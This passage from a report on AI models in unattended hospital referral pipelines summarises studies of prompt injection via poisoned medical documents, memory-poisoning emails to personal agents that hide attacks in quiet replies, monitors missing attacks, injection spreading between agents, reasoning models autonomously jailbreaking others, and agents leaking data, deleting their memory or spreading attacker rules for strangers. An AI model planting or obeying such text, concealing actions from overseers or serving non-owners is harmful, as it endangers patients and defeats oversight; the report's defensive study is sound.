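| Llama 3.1 70B | 34–87% | 34–38% | 56–59% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 51–66% | 8% | 53% |
| MedGemma 27B | 33–67% | 3–27% | 33–56% |
| Meditron 70B | 15–94% | 45–53% | 73–81% |

For eight of the 13 models, direct attacks caused serious harm more often than document-borne ones, regardless of how the unreadable verdicts are counted. For the other five, four of which were specially trained on medical text, the ranges overlap, so it is unclear which kind of attack caused serious harm more often. Medical training gave no general protection, since the medically trained Meditron 70B did worse with poisoned documents than the general-purpose Qwen 2.5 72B.

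The benchmark's direct and document-borne attacks differ in style and in the questions they accompany, as well as in channel, so the comparison doesn't show that documents are a safer channel. The direct attacks accompany questions about medication and emergencies, where a wrong answer can quickly injure someone, while the document-borne attacks accompany questions about general information and guidelines. A poisoned document about an emergency might do as much harm as a typed attack, but the benchmark has no such items.

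The absolute percentages are not very reliable. When a different model, Mixtral 8x7B, judged the answers to direct attacks, it rated fewer than 2% of them as serious for every model tested. The main judge had rated 50% or more as serious, counting only answers for which it gave a readable verdict. Two physicians scored 300 answers and agreed 97% of the time on whether the harm was serious, but Lee, Jang and Choi acknowledge that this does not establish how well the judge matches the physicians. The most robust finding is that attacks placed in documents led to moderate errors, such as misrepresented evidence, more often than direct attacks did.

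A smaller check in July 2026 included GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Neither gave a seriously harmful answer to any of the 64 document-borne attacks, although with so few attempts the true rate could still be nearly 5%. The judge rated 41% of GPT-5.5's answers and 55% of Gemini's as at least moderately harmful. It also classed about 80% of each model's answers as refusals, so it must have rated some refusals as harmful. The moderate ratings may therefore reflect how the judge scored answers more than how the models behaved.

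### Orders, false claims and honest mistakes

Most of the benchmark's poisoned documents use persuasive injections, which mislead the model without giving it instructions. They overstate weak evidence, leave out a contraindication, raise a dose, cite an invented study or describe emergency symptoms as minor. In one example, a study supports home visits and phone calls for tuberculosis patients, but a planted editor's note advises against both. A small Qwen model adopted the note's advice, while a larger one detected that the note contradicted the study.

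The larger model could do this because its input included the true findings. But a referral letter is often the only source for the information it contains. Suppose a family doctor refers a patient with painful joints whose C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation, is 8, which is only slightly raised. An attacker could leave that number alone and add a sentence ordering the software to class the patient as most urgent, or could change the 8 to 80 and add nothing. A typist could also enter 80 by accident.

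A letter altered on purpose and one mistyped by accident may be identical word for word. A model that reads them correctly should rate both as more urgent, and training against injection won't help it tell them apart, because they differ only in what the writer intended. Honest mistakes are common, as the recheck of research entries at Tübingen showed. They make some patients look sicker and others healthier, and a hospital can estimate how often they occur by checking a sample. An attacker picks the one value that changes the category and can use the same trick again. Checking the value against the laboratory's own record would catch both, provided the hospital has access to that record.

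When planted text gives the model an order, a filter can look for wording that addresses software or mentions the hospital's sorting categories, since a referral letter has little reason to do either. Filtering is still difficult because doctors legitimately write requests in their letters, such as asking for an appointment within two weeks, and the EchoLeak email got past Microsoft's filter by resembling instructions to a person.

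A false clinical claim offers no such clue. Two physicians rated the clinical plausibility of 100 of the benchmark's generated passages at an average of 4.2 out of 5. Lee, Jang and Choi also tried using a small model to remove instructions from documents before the main model read them. The rate of moderate or serious harm fell for four of the 13 models, stayed the same for three and rose for six. They present this as a diagnostic experiment, not a finished defence, and a filter that removes instructions is unlikely to remove a wrong dose.

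A hospital also cannot reject letters just because they report alarming results, since those letters describe its sickest patients. Suppose one letter in 10,000 contains a planted claim, and a filter catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 1% of honest letters. Among 10,000 letters, it would flag about 100 honest ones and, on average, 0.9 planted ones. Staff would check about 110 letters for each planted claim they found, and would soon expect any flagged letter to be a false alarm.

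False claims are also less powerful than instructions. An invented blood result can change the category of the patient it describes, but it cannot make an agent email records to a stranger. The problem is not new, because a human reader would also believe an invented C-reactive protein of 80. A human might phone the clinic if the number did not fit the rest of the letter, but the nightly program can pass such letters to a person only if someone has designed it to. High scores in the system cards do not show that a model would catch the false result, because OpenAI's indirect tests measure resistance to malicious instructions. A model that ignored every such instruction could still move the patient up the list because of a false blood result.

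## What changes when nobody is watching the run

At two in the morning, the referral model has nobody to ask about a doubtful blood result and must choose a category anyway. Someone watching the run might notice the problem in time to correct it.

### Who hears from a scheduled run

During an attended run, the personal agents that Zhang and colleagues studied can describe their progress, ask for clarification, or ask for confirmation before a sensitive step. Their owner can correct mistakes as they appear. In a background run, where software supplies the opening text, a question from the model may get no answer before the run ends.

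The owner may not see the question, because some agents show results only under certain conditions. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, by default instructs the model to reply with a fixed acknowledgement when nothing needs attention. It then removes the acknowledgement and discards the whole reply if 300 characters or fewer remain. Hermes Agent, a similar system, suppresses any scheduled answer that contains a silence marker. A third, NanoClaw, has no such rule but sends no message if the answer is empty.

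These rules spare owners repeated messages reporting that nothing happened, but they can also hide a warning. If an OpenClaw model mentioned a suspicious email in one sentence and also included the acknowledgement, its owner would never see that sentence.

Even in an attended run, people don't see everything. Zhang and colleagues assume that the owner reads the agent's replies but not its private reasoning or tool calls, which these products normally hide. Some have a setting to show tool calls, but an agent that works day and night makes more of them than most people could follow.

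### The same attack in background and attended runs

Zhang and colleagues measured how much the type of run matters to an attacker. They wrote 108 cases, each built around a false memory that an attacker wants an agent to store, on subjects including health, money and computer security. They used 52 cases to train a model that writes attack emails and kept 56 for testing. In each test, the attacker sent one email, which arrived among ordinary ones, and never saw a reply. The agent checked the inbox either because a user had asked it to or because a scheduler had started it. In a separate session afterwards, the researchers asked the agent an ordinary question to test whether the false memory changed its behaviour.

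An attack fully succeeded only if the agent stored the memory, its visible reply didn't reveal the attack, and the memory later changed what the agent did. Each cell in the table shows the rate for background runs first and attended runs second.

| Model | Agent stored the memory | Reply gave nothing away | Full success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.4% / 94.6% | 100% / 82.1% | 87.5% / 75.0% |
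| Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% / 51.8% | 73.2% / 51.8% | 71.4% / 48.2% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 92.9% / 92.9% | 94.6% / 80.4% | 80.4% / 71.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 94.6% / 98.2% | 94.6% / 21.4% | 78.6% / 21.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 96.4% / 89.3% | 100% / 96.4% | 91.1% / 76.8% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 96.4% / 96.4% | 87.5% / 51.8% | 75.0% / 42.9% |

For all six models, the attack succeeded more often in background runs. For GPT-5.4 the difference is only seven cases, 49 versus 42, which could be chance. Chance is less likely to explain a difference in the same direction across all six models.

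For four of the models, the number of stored memories differed by at most two between the two kinds of run. Their higher full success rates in the background came mainly from replies that didn't reveal the attack. In the most extreme case, MiniMax-M2.5 stored the memory in 53 background runs and 55 attended ones, but the attack fully succeeded in 44 background runs and only 12 attended ones. Zhang and colleagues found that this model tends to include its reasoning in its visible replies, which exposed the attack to users in attended runs. They point out that training models to work quietly and answer briefly may therefore make attacks harder to notice.

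Unlike the others, Sonnet 4.6 also stored fewer memories with a user present (29) than without one (41). In each kind of run, the share of replies that revealed nothing about the suspicious email equals the share of memories stored. That would fit a model that mentions the email whenever it doesn't fall for it, even when running in the background.

For some models, running in the background makes a crude attack more likely to work as well as harder to notice. The trained attack left little room for a difference between background and attended runs, because it planted almost every memory in five of the six models. Zhang and colleagues also tried a plain request that no model had refined. Grok 4.1 Fast stored the memory in 87.5% of background runs and 41.1% of attended ones. The rates were 28.6% and 3.6% for Sonnet 4.5, and 25.0% and 3.6% for MiniMax-M2.5. The plain request never worked on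 GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6 in either kind of run.

The experiment does not isolate the reason, because the two kinds of run also had different instructions. The attended user asked the agent to summarise the emails, so a full answer would naturally mention the attacker's email. The background instruction asked for a report only if something needed attention. With the same instruction, whichever it was, scheduled and attended runs might reveal equally much. If so, a hospital could see more of what happens in its unattended runs by rewriting their instructions.

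The rates would not apply to a hospital. Zhang and colleagues kept only the 108 of 200 candidate memories that changed GPT-5.4's behaviour when inserted directly, which makes later success more likely. A language model, not a person, judged whether a reply revealed the attack, and a run that produced no text counted as unnoticed. The cases covered only personal agents with one owner, and only the text of emails, without attachments or images. The models are several months older than the current ones, and GPT-6 Astra has since resisted nearly all the indirect attacks in OpenAI's own tests. The nightly referral model cannot store a memory unless someone gives it somewhere to store one.

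### Asking the agent what it did

When users asked the agent to state what it had checked and what actions it had taken, the attack's full success rate against GPT-5.4 on OpenClaw fell from 75.0% to 1.8%, or one case in 56. The agent still stored the false memory in 67.9% of cases, and the memory still changed its later behaviour in 48.2%. The request mostly exposed the attack without preventing it, so it would have done little for a user who skimmed the reply and left the memory in place.

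Other models disclosed less. The full success rate against Sonnet 4.6 fell from 48.2% to 23.2%. Sonnet 4.5 stored the memory in 94.6% of cases, and in a quarter of all its runs, the reply revealed nothing even though the user had asked for an account.

Operators could use a standing prompt to request the same account every night, although Zhang and colleagues tested the request only in attended runs. Someone would then have to read the reports, and the thirtieth identical report is likely to get less attention than the first. The model also writes each report after reading the planted text, so the text can influence both what the model does and how it describes what it did. If ordinary software logged every tool call and memory change, staff would not have to rely on the model's description.

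Zhang and colleagues tried a monitoring model, AgentDoG, that examines the full record of a run. It was a poor substitute for an owner who reads the log carefully, missing 93% of the attacks on OpenClaw and 40% of those on the separate agent the researchers built for the Sonnet models.

### Planted text that takes effect later

How often a false memory affects an agent's work depends on where the agent stores it. OpenClaw loads certain memory files into every run, so a false sentence in them can influence any later task. Other systems store memories in a database and retrieve only those that seem relevant, so a planted memory may go unused for months. But when Zhang and colleagues replaced OpenClaw's memory files with a searchable database, the attack still fully succeeded against GPT-5.4 in 85.7% of background runs.

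*Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) describes attacks in which outside text enters through one route, persists, and later takes effect through another, without further action by the attacker. Besides the agent's memory, the text might persist in a file, a scheduled job, or a "skill", a set of instructions that the agent saves for reuse.

In the main example, an email recommends a daily check of the computer's health and includes a web address that the attacker controls. The agent summarises the email in its memory. Days later, the owner remembers the tip and asks the agent to set up the check. The agent finds its note and creates a scheduled job that sends data to the attacker's address.

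OpenClaw allows only the owner to create scheduled jobs, and here the owner did ask for one. The restriction fails because it checks who made the request but not where the address came from. OpenClaw attaches a warning to outside text, but passes it only to the model, and no later check uses it. Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who has none. Once the job exists, the scheduler runs it without calling the model, so replacing the model with one that resists injection would not stop it.

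Maloyan and Namiot traced this route through OpenClaw's source code but have not yet measured how often such an attack would succeed. The attack also depends on the owner happening to ask for the right thing. Zhang and colleagues provide stronger evidence that planted text can last from one session to the next, but they did not follow their agents over weeks of use, when newer memories might displace a false one.

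The referral pipeline has no memory between letters, since each letter gets the same standing prompt and a fresh run. But false information can carry over through the patient's record. Suppose the hospital files the model's one-sentence explanation in the record, and that sentence repeats the false C-reactive protein of 80. When another clinic refers the patient a year later, the program may include the sentence in its extracts from the record. The sentence would then look like the hospital's own note, and deleting the original letter would not remove it. The hospital can prevent this by leaving the model's earlier explanations out of the extracts.

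### Refusing in a fixed format

The program that builds the worklist requires answers in a format it can process, such as JSON, in which every value has a label. If the only permitted answers are four urgency categories, the model has no clear way to report that a letter looks altered or that an instruction seems wrong. Some software also blocks every token that would break the format, which makes a refusal in words impossible. Adding a fifth category for letters the model cannot sort, and sending those letters to a person, would give the model a way to refuse.

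It is harder to establish whether a fixed format also makes models more willing to do harm. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) tested 72 models as controllers of a simulated robot in a patient's room. Each model received 270 undisguised harmful instructions, one at a time. It could refuse or return a JSON command that used one of the robot's 11 skills. A judge model then checked whether each response broke the American Medical Association's ethical principles.

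On average, the models broke the rules in 54.4% of cases, with individual models ranging from 6.3% to 98.1%. Nakao and Takemoto suggest that the required format may be partly responsible, citing earlier work in which models refused harmful requests less often when they had to produce structured output than when they answered in ordinary prose. Their own experiment cannot test this, because every model worked in the same format. They also turned off extended reasoning wherever they could, which may have affected the results. A proper test would have the same models respond to the same instructions once in free text and once in JSON.

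The study offers better evidence about misuse by insiders. Most model families refused theft and physical destruction more reliably than instructions to change a device's settings or delay an emergency response, which resemble ordinary orders. If an administrator added a sentence to the referral system's standing prompt that moved expensive patients down the list, it would also resemble ordinary administration. The comparison is imperfect because the harmful orders in the study arrived as user messages, not in the standing prompt.

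The median violation rate was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Privacy rules push many hospitals towards running open-weight models on their own computers. The 17 Llama models averaged 80.7%, and the Tübingen team used a Llama model to read cancer notes. Newer and larger open models did better, but medical training gave no reliable advantage.

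Adding a reminder to behave responsibly helped only slightly, lowering the average violation rate from 90.1% to 84.6% among the 17 models with the highest rates. It also made one small medical model refuse 96.3% of harmless instructions, up from 7.0%. A person giving the instructions would notice the refusals at once, but in a background run they could accumulate unnoticed in a log and leave the worklist incomplete.

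### What a reviewing clinician can catch

Hospitals often answer concerns like these by saying that the model only makes suggestions and a clinician decides. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy*, a survey by Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2025), rests on a similar assumption. At the highest of its four levels, an agent gathers earlier results, drafts an order and places it in a queue for a clinician to sign.

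Review is a safeguard when the clinician has the source at hand and a reason to look at it. A rheumatologist who examines the patient with the supposed C-reactive protein of 80 can repeat the test before prescribing. That protects the patient from the wrong treatment, but someone else has still lost an urgent appointment.

Human review is a weaker safeguard when the reviewer sees only a plausible suggestion and has many more to get through. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestions with too little scrutiny. The low count of recorded responses to Stanford's surgical tool cannot show whether doctors there do this. To find out, researchers would have to show clinicians suggestions known to be wrong and compare their decisions with those they make unaided. A hospital could run a simple version of this test by adding a few invented referrals, each assigned the wrong category,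 to the worklist and counting how many the nurse corrects.

Even careful reviewers tend to check only the cases the system selects. When Stanford's hospice screening picks 10 to 40 patients from 600 charts, a clinician who reads every selected chart can remove patients who don't qualify, but won't find one the model wrongly passed over, because nobody opened the other 560 or more charts. Similarly, a nurse in the referral clinic who double-checks the urgent group can catch a patient who shouldn't be there, but won't see a seriously ill patient whom planted text has moved to the routine group.

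Reading a random sample of letters from every category would help expose altered ones. If the nurse reads one letter in ten, chosen at random, she has a 10% chance of seeing a single altered letter. If someone sends 15 altered letters, the chance that she reads at least one is 1 − 0.9^15, or about 79%. Sampling is therefore much better at exposing a repeated attack than a single one, provided she recognises the altered letters she reads.

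Approving the final answer also doesn't cover everything that happened during the run. In the attacks that fully succeeded, the harmful step was a change to the agent's memory. The agent's reply showed no sign of it, so an owner asked to approve that reply would have had no reason to object. An approval step therefore has to cover whatever the model stores for later, as well as the answer it shows.

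### Harm without an attacker

The same gaps also let unintentional errors spread. Ye, Dineen and colleagues cite comparisons in which tools for extracting medical concepts often missed negations and misread abbreviations, so a note ruling out cancer could be recorded as a cancer diagnosis. They also cite studies in which small formatting changes altered a language model's answers, although most of those studies date from 2023 and 2024, and newer models may be less sensitive to format.

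Suppose an outside clinic adopts a new letter template that puts blood results in an attachment, and the hospital's program reads only the letter. Nobody has done anything wrong, but the model finds no abnormal result and places the clinic's patients in the routine group. If the clinic sends five letters a night, the hospital could missort up to 150 patients in a month. A nurse reading the letters would probably open the attachment or ask where the results were within the first few.

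The standing prompt can make such failures harder to spot. The one at Tübingen told the model to enter a default for any value missing from a note. That is sensible for a research database, but readers then cannot tell from the entry whether nobody performed the test or the model overlooked the result. Similarly, a worklist with no urgent patients might result from a quiet day, a program that stopped halfway, or a model that returned answers the program could not read.

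An agent with a memory can also follow an honest instruction for too long. A clinic might write that it cannot see new patients this week because a doctor is ill. If the agent stores only that the clinic cannot see new patients, it may keep sending them elsewhere after the doctor returns. The clinic would see only that fewer referrals were arriving.

Simple counts would catch some of these failures. Each morning the program could show how many letters arrived, how many the model sorted, how many it could not read, and how the number in each category compares with a normal night. This would reveal a run that stopped early, and perhaps a clinic whose patients had all been marked routine, but it would not reveal one patient in the wrong group.

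## When the text comes from other models

If a hospital's nurse has no time to read every letter, the hospital might add a second model to check the referral model's work. Software would pass each urgency category and explanation to the second model, which would approve or correct them. This text is untrusted because a letter from outside the hospital may have shaped it, even though no person types it and it comes from the hospital's own systems.

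### How planted text passes from model to model

In the nightly pipeline, one model call drafts the worklist from explanations that another call wrote. If an explanation repeats a planted sentence, that sentence arrives in the same format as the legitimate ones. A filter on incoming letters would not catch it, because it is now passing between two parts of the hospital's own software. A clerk summarising letters by hand might also pass on a false blood result, but would probably not copy out an instruction addressed to a computer.

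In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) measured this kind of spread in a pipeline of six agents that analysed financial documents. They tried 14 types of attack with 50 texts each. Attacks through documents and tool results succeeded 43% of the time, attacks through messages between agents 31%, and attacks typed by a user 19%. They used three old models and report only the most vulnerable model's result for each type of attack, so current models would probably do better.

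Paul and Nandy reduced the rate for messages between agents to 2.8% by attaching a cryptographic signature and a record of origin to each message. The record is important because a signature proves only which agent sent a message, and an agent that passes on a planted sentence would sign it like any other.

Models also tend to defer to one another. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) reports that every model tested carried out a harmful request when another agent made it. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) found that models rely too heavily on other models' opinions, even when these contradict what they know. In *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), agents set to trust each other more disclosed more information that the task did not require, and some disclosed too much even at the lowest trust setting. In a hospital, an agent with access to patient records could pass them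 to an agent that should not have them.

### Panels of model doctors

Some medical systems have several models discuss a case in the hope that they will catch each other's mistakes. In *The Model Knows Better*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) tested two such systems, MDAgents and MedAgents, to see whether the models also catch planted text. MDAgents rates each case's complexity and assigns it to one model acting as a clinician, to a team, or to several teams. MedAgents assembles a group of models acting as specialists, combines their analyses into a report, and has them revise it until they agree.

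The researchers ran the systems on two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Llama 3.3 70B, and compared them with a model working alone. Most tests used 591 questions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam. For each question, they picked a wrong answer at random and added one passage supporting it to the end of the patient's record. Of the eight kinds of passage they used, two gave the model orders and six were persuasive injections, such as an invented study or a note claiming that specialists had agreed on the answer. The attack success rate was the share of correct answers that changed to the attacker's answer when the passage was added.

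With Qwen, the attacks succeeded in 26.8% of cases against the MDAgents team and 28.7% against the single model. With Llama, they succeeded more often against the team (60.9%) than against the single model (52.2%). MedAgents did somewhat better, at 21.7% with Qwen. In one example, MDAgents correctly recommended the drug zidovudine for a newborn exposed to HIV. After the researchers added a note citing an expert consensus, it recommended reassuring the parents instead.

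The two models had different weaknesses. With Llama, MDAgents followed each of the two passages that gave orders at least 97% of the time, but with Qwen it followed one in 57.6% of cases and the other in only 6.6%. The expert-consensus note, which resembles what specialists write in records every day, worked on both models, in 38.3% of cases with Qwen and 53.4% with Llama. Existing defences could stop the orders almost completely, but even with the best of them the note worked in 31% of cases with Qwen and 44% with Llama.

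### Why the agents do not outvote the attacker

Voting corrects mistakes only when the voters make different ones. If three readers each err independently with probability p, a majority errs with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³. At p = 0.2, that is about 10%, half the error rate of a single reader. If the same cause misleads all three together, the majority errs 20% of the time, as often as a single reader. When p is above one half, voting increases the error rate even if the readers are independent. At p = 0.6, the majority errs about 65% of the time.

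In MDAgents and MedAgents, every agent reads the same record, so the planted passage reaches all of them before discussion begins. Sakib and colleagues found that most agents in a Llama team agreed on a wrong answer for about one record in five without an attack, and for almost two thirds of records with the passage. When the passage was present, the wrong answer was nearly always the attacker's.

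Discussion can also remove disagreement that would have been a useful warning. Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, had three agents vote on medical exam questions, read a summary of each other's analyses, and vote again, with no attacker involved. On MedQA, the share of questions with unanimous votes rose from 56–90%, depending on the model, to 84–97%. When the agents became unanimous after a two-to-one split, the final answer was right only 58% to 63% of the time, compared with 81% to 94% when they had been unanimous from the start. An agent that held the only correct answer in such a split switched to the majority's wrong one in 59% to 72% of cases.

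Nguyen and colleagues recommend using the votes cast before discussion to decide which cases a clinician should see. That would help with ordinary errors but less with planted text, which can make even the first votes unanimous and wrong.

A hospital could instead use models from different companies, but their errors overlap too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. Neither study involved an attack, but they suggest that a persuasive note that fools one good model has a fair chance of fooling the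 next.

Agents have a better chance of rejecting false text when it enters the discussion and not the record, since they can still compare it with clean data. In *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions*, Liu, Mehta and colleagues (2026) inserted comments into simulated conversations between doctors and patients. Correct comments raised diagnostic accuracy by up to 40%, and wrong or biased ones lowered it by up to 6%. That drop looks small beside the attack rates on MedQA, though the two studies measured different things.

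### Checking judgments against findings

When a model had followed a planted passage, Sakib and colleagues showed it the passage again and asked whether the patient's findings supported it. Both Qwen and Llama now rejected the passage in 84% to 89% of cases. The models had enough medical knowledge to see the problem but did not apply it while answering the question. The researchers built a defence around this second look. It leaves the medical system as it is and starts once the system has given an answer:

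1. A small model labels each sentence in the record as a finding or a judgment. Findings are what someone reported, observed or measured. Judgments include diagnoses, recommendations and instructions. Doctors' notes often keep the two apart already.
2. A larger model checks whether any of the judgments supports the system's answer or rules out an alternative. If none does, the answer stands, because a planted judgment is unlikely to have caused it.
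3. Otherwise, the larger model tests every judgment against the findings and its own medical knowledge. It does not see the system's answer, and its instructions tell it to ignore who supposedly made the judgment, so a claim of expert consensus carries no weight.
4. Software deletes the judgments that fail, and the medical system answers once more from what is left.

In the newborn's case, the record included both a true judgment that the mother's detectable level of virus put the baby at high risk and the planted note recommending reassurance. Only the true judgment passed the check, and MDAgents went back to recommending zidovudine.

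The separation in the first step prevents the planted text from serving as evidence for itself. In a smaller test on 100 questions, the researchers left that step out, and the expert-consensus note succeeded in 33% to 40% of cases instead of 10%.

The best earlier defence was PromptArmor, which uses a model to find injected text and then removes it. The table shows attack success rates on MedQA across all eight kinds of passage.

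| System | No defence | PromptArmor | Checking judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, Qwen | 28.7% | 14.3% | 4.1% |
| MDAgents, Qwen | 26.8% | 15.0% | 3.7% |
| MedAgents, Qwen | 21.7% | 9.9% | 4.2% |
| Single model, Llama | 52.2% | 17.7% | 5.6% |
| MDAgents, Llama | 60.9% | 23.9% | 7.4% |

Accuracy on questions without an attack fell by at most 0.4 percentage points. On MedMisBench, which adds misleading context to exam questions, the defence also lowered the attack success rate against MDAgents from 26–43% to about 5%. PromptArmor detected none of the misleading texts in that benchmark, because they are persuasive but contain no instructions.

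It did less well on the Medical Prompt Injection Benchmark, where models write free-text advice after reading a poisoned document. Harmful answers from MDAgents fell from 26.5% to 14.1% with Qwen and from 33.3% to 19.9% with Llama. Protection is therefore likely to be weaker in a hospital pipeline that drafts advice than in one that picks from a short list of categories.

An attacker who knows about the defence can succeed more often. Passages written to defeat one of its steps succeeded in 3% to 14% of cases, compared with 19% to 52% without the defence. When an attacking model could read the system's answer and rewrite its passage up to five times, it succeeded in 27% to 35% of cases, compared with 54% to 84% without the defence. The 3% to 14% range is the better guide to the nightly pipeline, because the sender of a referral letter cannot see the hospital's answers.

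### Costs, lost judgments and false findings

The checks cost about $2 per 1,000 records. A hospital receiving 200 letters a night would pay around 40 cents, or more if the letters are longer than exam questions, because the small model runs once per sentence.

The defence's larger drawback is that it deletes some true judgments. To measure this, Sakib and colleagues added notes that supported the correct answer. On MedQA, the notes raised the accuracy of MDAgents running on Qwen from 89% to 98%, but only to 93% with the defence on. On the hardest questions in MedMisBench, they raised accuracy from 37% to 83%, but only to 52% with the defence on. The checking model keeps only the judgments it can confirm, so it tends to discard expert advice where that advice would help the medical system most.

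In a referral clinic, this could hurt the patients at greatest risk. A family doctor might write that she suspects giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can quickly cause blindness, because of something she noticed but did not write down. If the recorded findings look mild, the checking model could delete the sentence that should have put the patient at the top of the list. The hospital could avoid this by sending the letter to a nurse whenever a judgment fails the check, instead of deleting the sentence. The defence intervened in only about 1% of cases on exam records without added text, but referral letters probably contain many more judgments, so the nurse would have more to read.

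The defence does not protect against false findings. If an attacker changes a C-reactive protein of 8 to 80, the small model correctly labels the number as a finding, and the checking model then uses it as evidence to test everything else. A false finding could even cause the defence to delete honest parts of the letter. Suppose the family doctor wrote that the joint pain looked like ordinary wear and could wait. With a result of 80 in the record, the checking model might delete her opinion as inconsistent with the findings. Sakib and colleagues place altered findings outside the scope of their defence and say that someone has to check them at the source of the data.

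The study has other limits. It used exam questions, not real records, and did not test commercial models. The researchers also chose the wrong answers at random, whereas a real attacker could pick the most believable ones.

### Models that jailbreak other models

A language model can replace the human in attacks that depend on conversation. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) gave written instructions to jailbreak other models to four reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Each attacking model then talked to each of nine target models for ten turns, with no human involvement, for each of 70 harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime, poisons and weapons. Three judge models scored every answer from 0 to 5, where 5 meant detailed guidance that a layperson could follow.

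The overall success rate of 97.14% means that 68 of the 70 requests received the highest score at least once across 36 pairings of attacker and target. It is not the share of conversations that ended in a jailbreak. Among the attackers, DeepSeek-R1 drew a top-scoring answer from at least one target on 90% of requests, while Qwen3 235B did so on 13%, largely because it kept revealing its plan. Among the targets, DeepSeek-V3 gave a top-scoring answer to 90% of requests, GPT-4o to 61% and Claude 4 Sonnet to 3%.

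The attacking model's ability to reason made a large difference. When Hagendorff and colleagues used a model without it, only four of 900 answers received the highest score. The attacker also needed guidance, since a brief order to jailbreak the target did not work. The study therefore gives no reason to expect a hospital's own models to start jailbreaking each other unprompted. Someone has to write the attacker's instructions, but only once, and software can then run the attack as often as that person likes.

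A closed institution is exposed to attack if its models exchange messages with outside models. The nightly referral pipeline sends no replies, so an outside model cannot hold a conversation with it. But if the hospital added an agent to arrange appointment times with the clinics' booking agents, an outsider's model could send that agent repeated messages, read the answers and adjust its approach. The hospital would then face attacks over several turns, even without a field for human prompts.

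These rates would not apply directly to such an agent. The study measured whether models gave out dangerous information, but a booking agent could do more harm by giving away an appointment or a patient's details. The target models also date from 2025 or earlier. In Franco's tests of newer Anthropic models, automated attacks that likewise used the target's replies succeeded only 5% to 9% of the time. When the researchers added a fixed reminder to refuse harmful requests to every incoming message, only five of 900 attacking messages jailbroke the older models. They did not test how often the reminder made the models refuse harmless requests.

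### Agents that obey strangers

An agent that talks to many people and other agents also has to work out whose instructions to follow. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six OpenClaw agents their own email accounts, memory, and access to shared chat channels and a computer's command line. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, and for two weeks twenty researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

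The agents did most of what strangers asked, as long as the request did not look harmful. One agent gave a list of 124 emails to a researcher who was not its owner after he claimed to be in a hurry, then gave him the full text of nine that had nothing to do with him. Another refused to reveal a social security number in an email, but when the researcher asked for the whole email, the agent sent it with the number, bank details and medical information included. In a hospital, a rule against disclosing a diagnosis would be of little use if the agent would still forward the letter that contains it.

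Identity checks were also easy to get around. When a researcher changed his display name to that of an agent's owner, the agent detected the impersonation because his account number had not changed. He then opened a new private channel, where the agent could not see the earlier exchange. There it accepted him as the owner and deleted its own memory and configuration files on his orders. Background runs have a similar weakness if they start without a record of what earlier runs found suspicious.

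Unsafe behaviour could also spread. One researcher persuaded an agent to write a set of rules with him and keep a link to them in its memory. The rules were in an online document that he could edit, and he later added new ones. The agent followed them, removing people from the chat server and trying to get other agents to shut down. It also sent the link to another agent without being told to. An attacker's rules can therefore reach a second agent, although this case does not show that the second agent obeyed them.

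Agreement between agents sometimes gave false reassurance. A researcher posing as the owner of two agents emailed them to say that an impostor had taken over the owner's chat account. Both agents rightly disbelieved him. But they confirmed their view by asking the chat account, which an impostor would have controlled if the story had been true, and each treated the other's agreement as further support.

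Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen and did not estimate how often they do. The agents had far more freedom than a hospital should allow, including unrestricted use of the command line, and people started most of the agents' actions. Some attacks failed. For example, one agent refused to pass hidden instructions to other agents in any form the researcher tried.

In another case, communication between agents improved security. One agent noticed that a researcher was making the same suspicious requests to both and warned the other, which said it would stop complying. Yet in a later test, a researcher posing as an agent's owner got it to email a false accusation against an invented person to all its contacts. The same channels can carry warnings and false alarms, so it is hard to restrict them without losing useful messages. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM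 Agent Systems* (2026) cites earlier work in which defences that slowed the spread of malicious instructions also made agents worse at working together. The referral pipeline would lose little from a strict limit on messages between models, since its worklist call needs only a category and a short explanation for each patient.

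## Tampering with the prompt, the connection or the model

Once a hospital removes the input field from its referral system, hundreds of clerks and doctors can no longer type instructions to the model. The hospital then depends more heavily on the few people who write the standing prompt, run the connection to the model, or supply the model, because they can change every run. An administrator who adds a sentence to the standing prompt affects all 200 of the next night's letters and every night's letters after that, while a clerk who misuses a chat window usually affects one patient at a time.

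Someone who changes the prompt does not need to know what the letters will contain. *System Prompt Poisoning* (2025) makes this point about system prompts in general and adds that the attacker does not have to be an insider. For example, a developer might install a software library whose hidden code rewrites the prompts in the developer's configuration.

Concentrating power in this way also makes oversight easier, because a hospital can supervise four administrators more closely than four thousand users and can compare a fixed prompt with an approved copy.

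### A line added to the standing prompt

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, measured how much one added instruction can change a model's medical advice. They took discharge notes from a large public database of critical-care patients and asked models whether to recommend a Covid-19 vaccine, which drugs to prescribe, and which tests to order. They trained on 1,000 notes and tested on 200.

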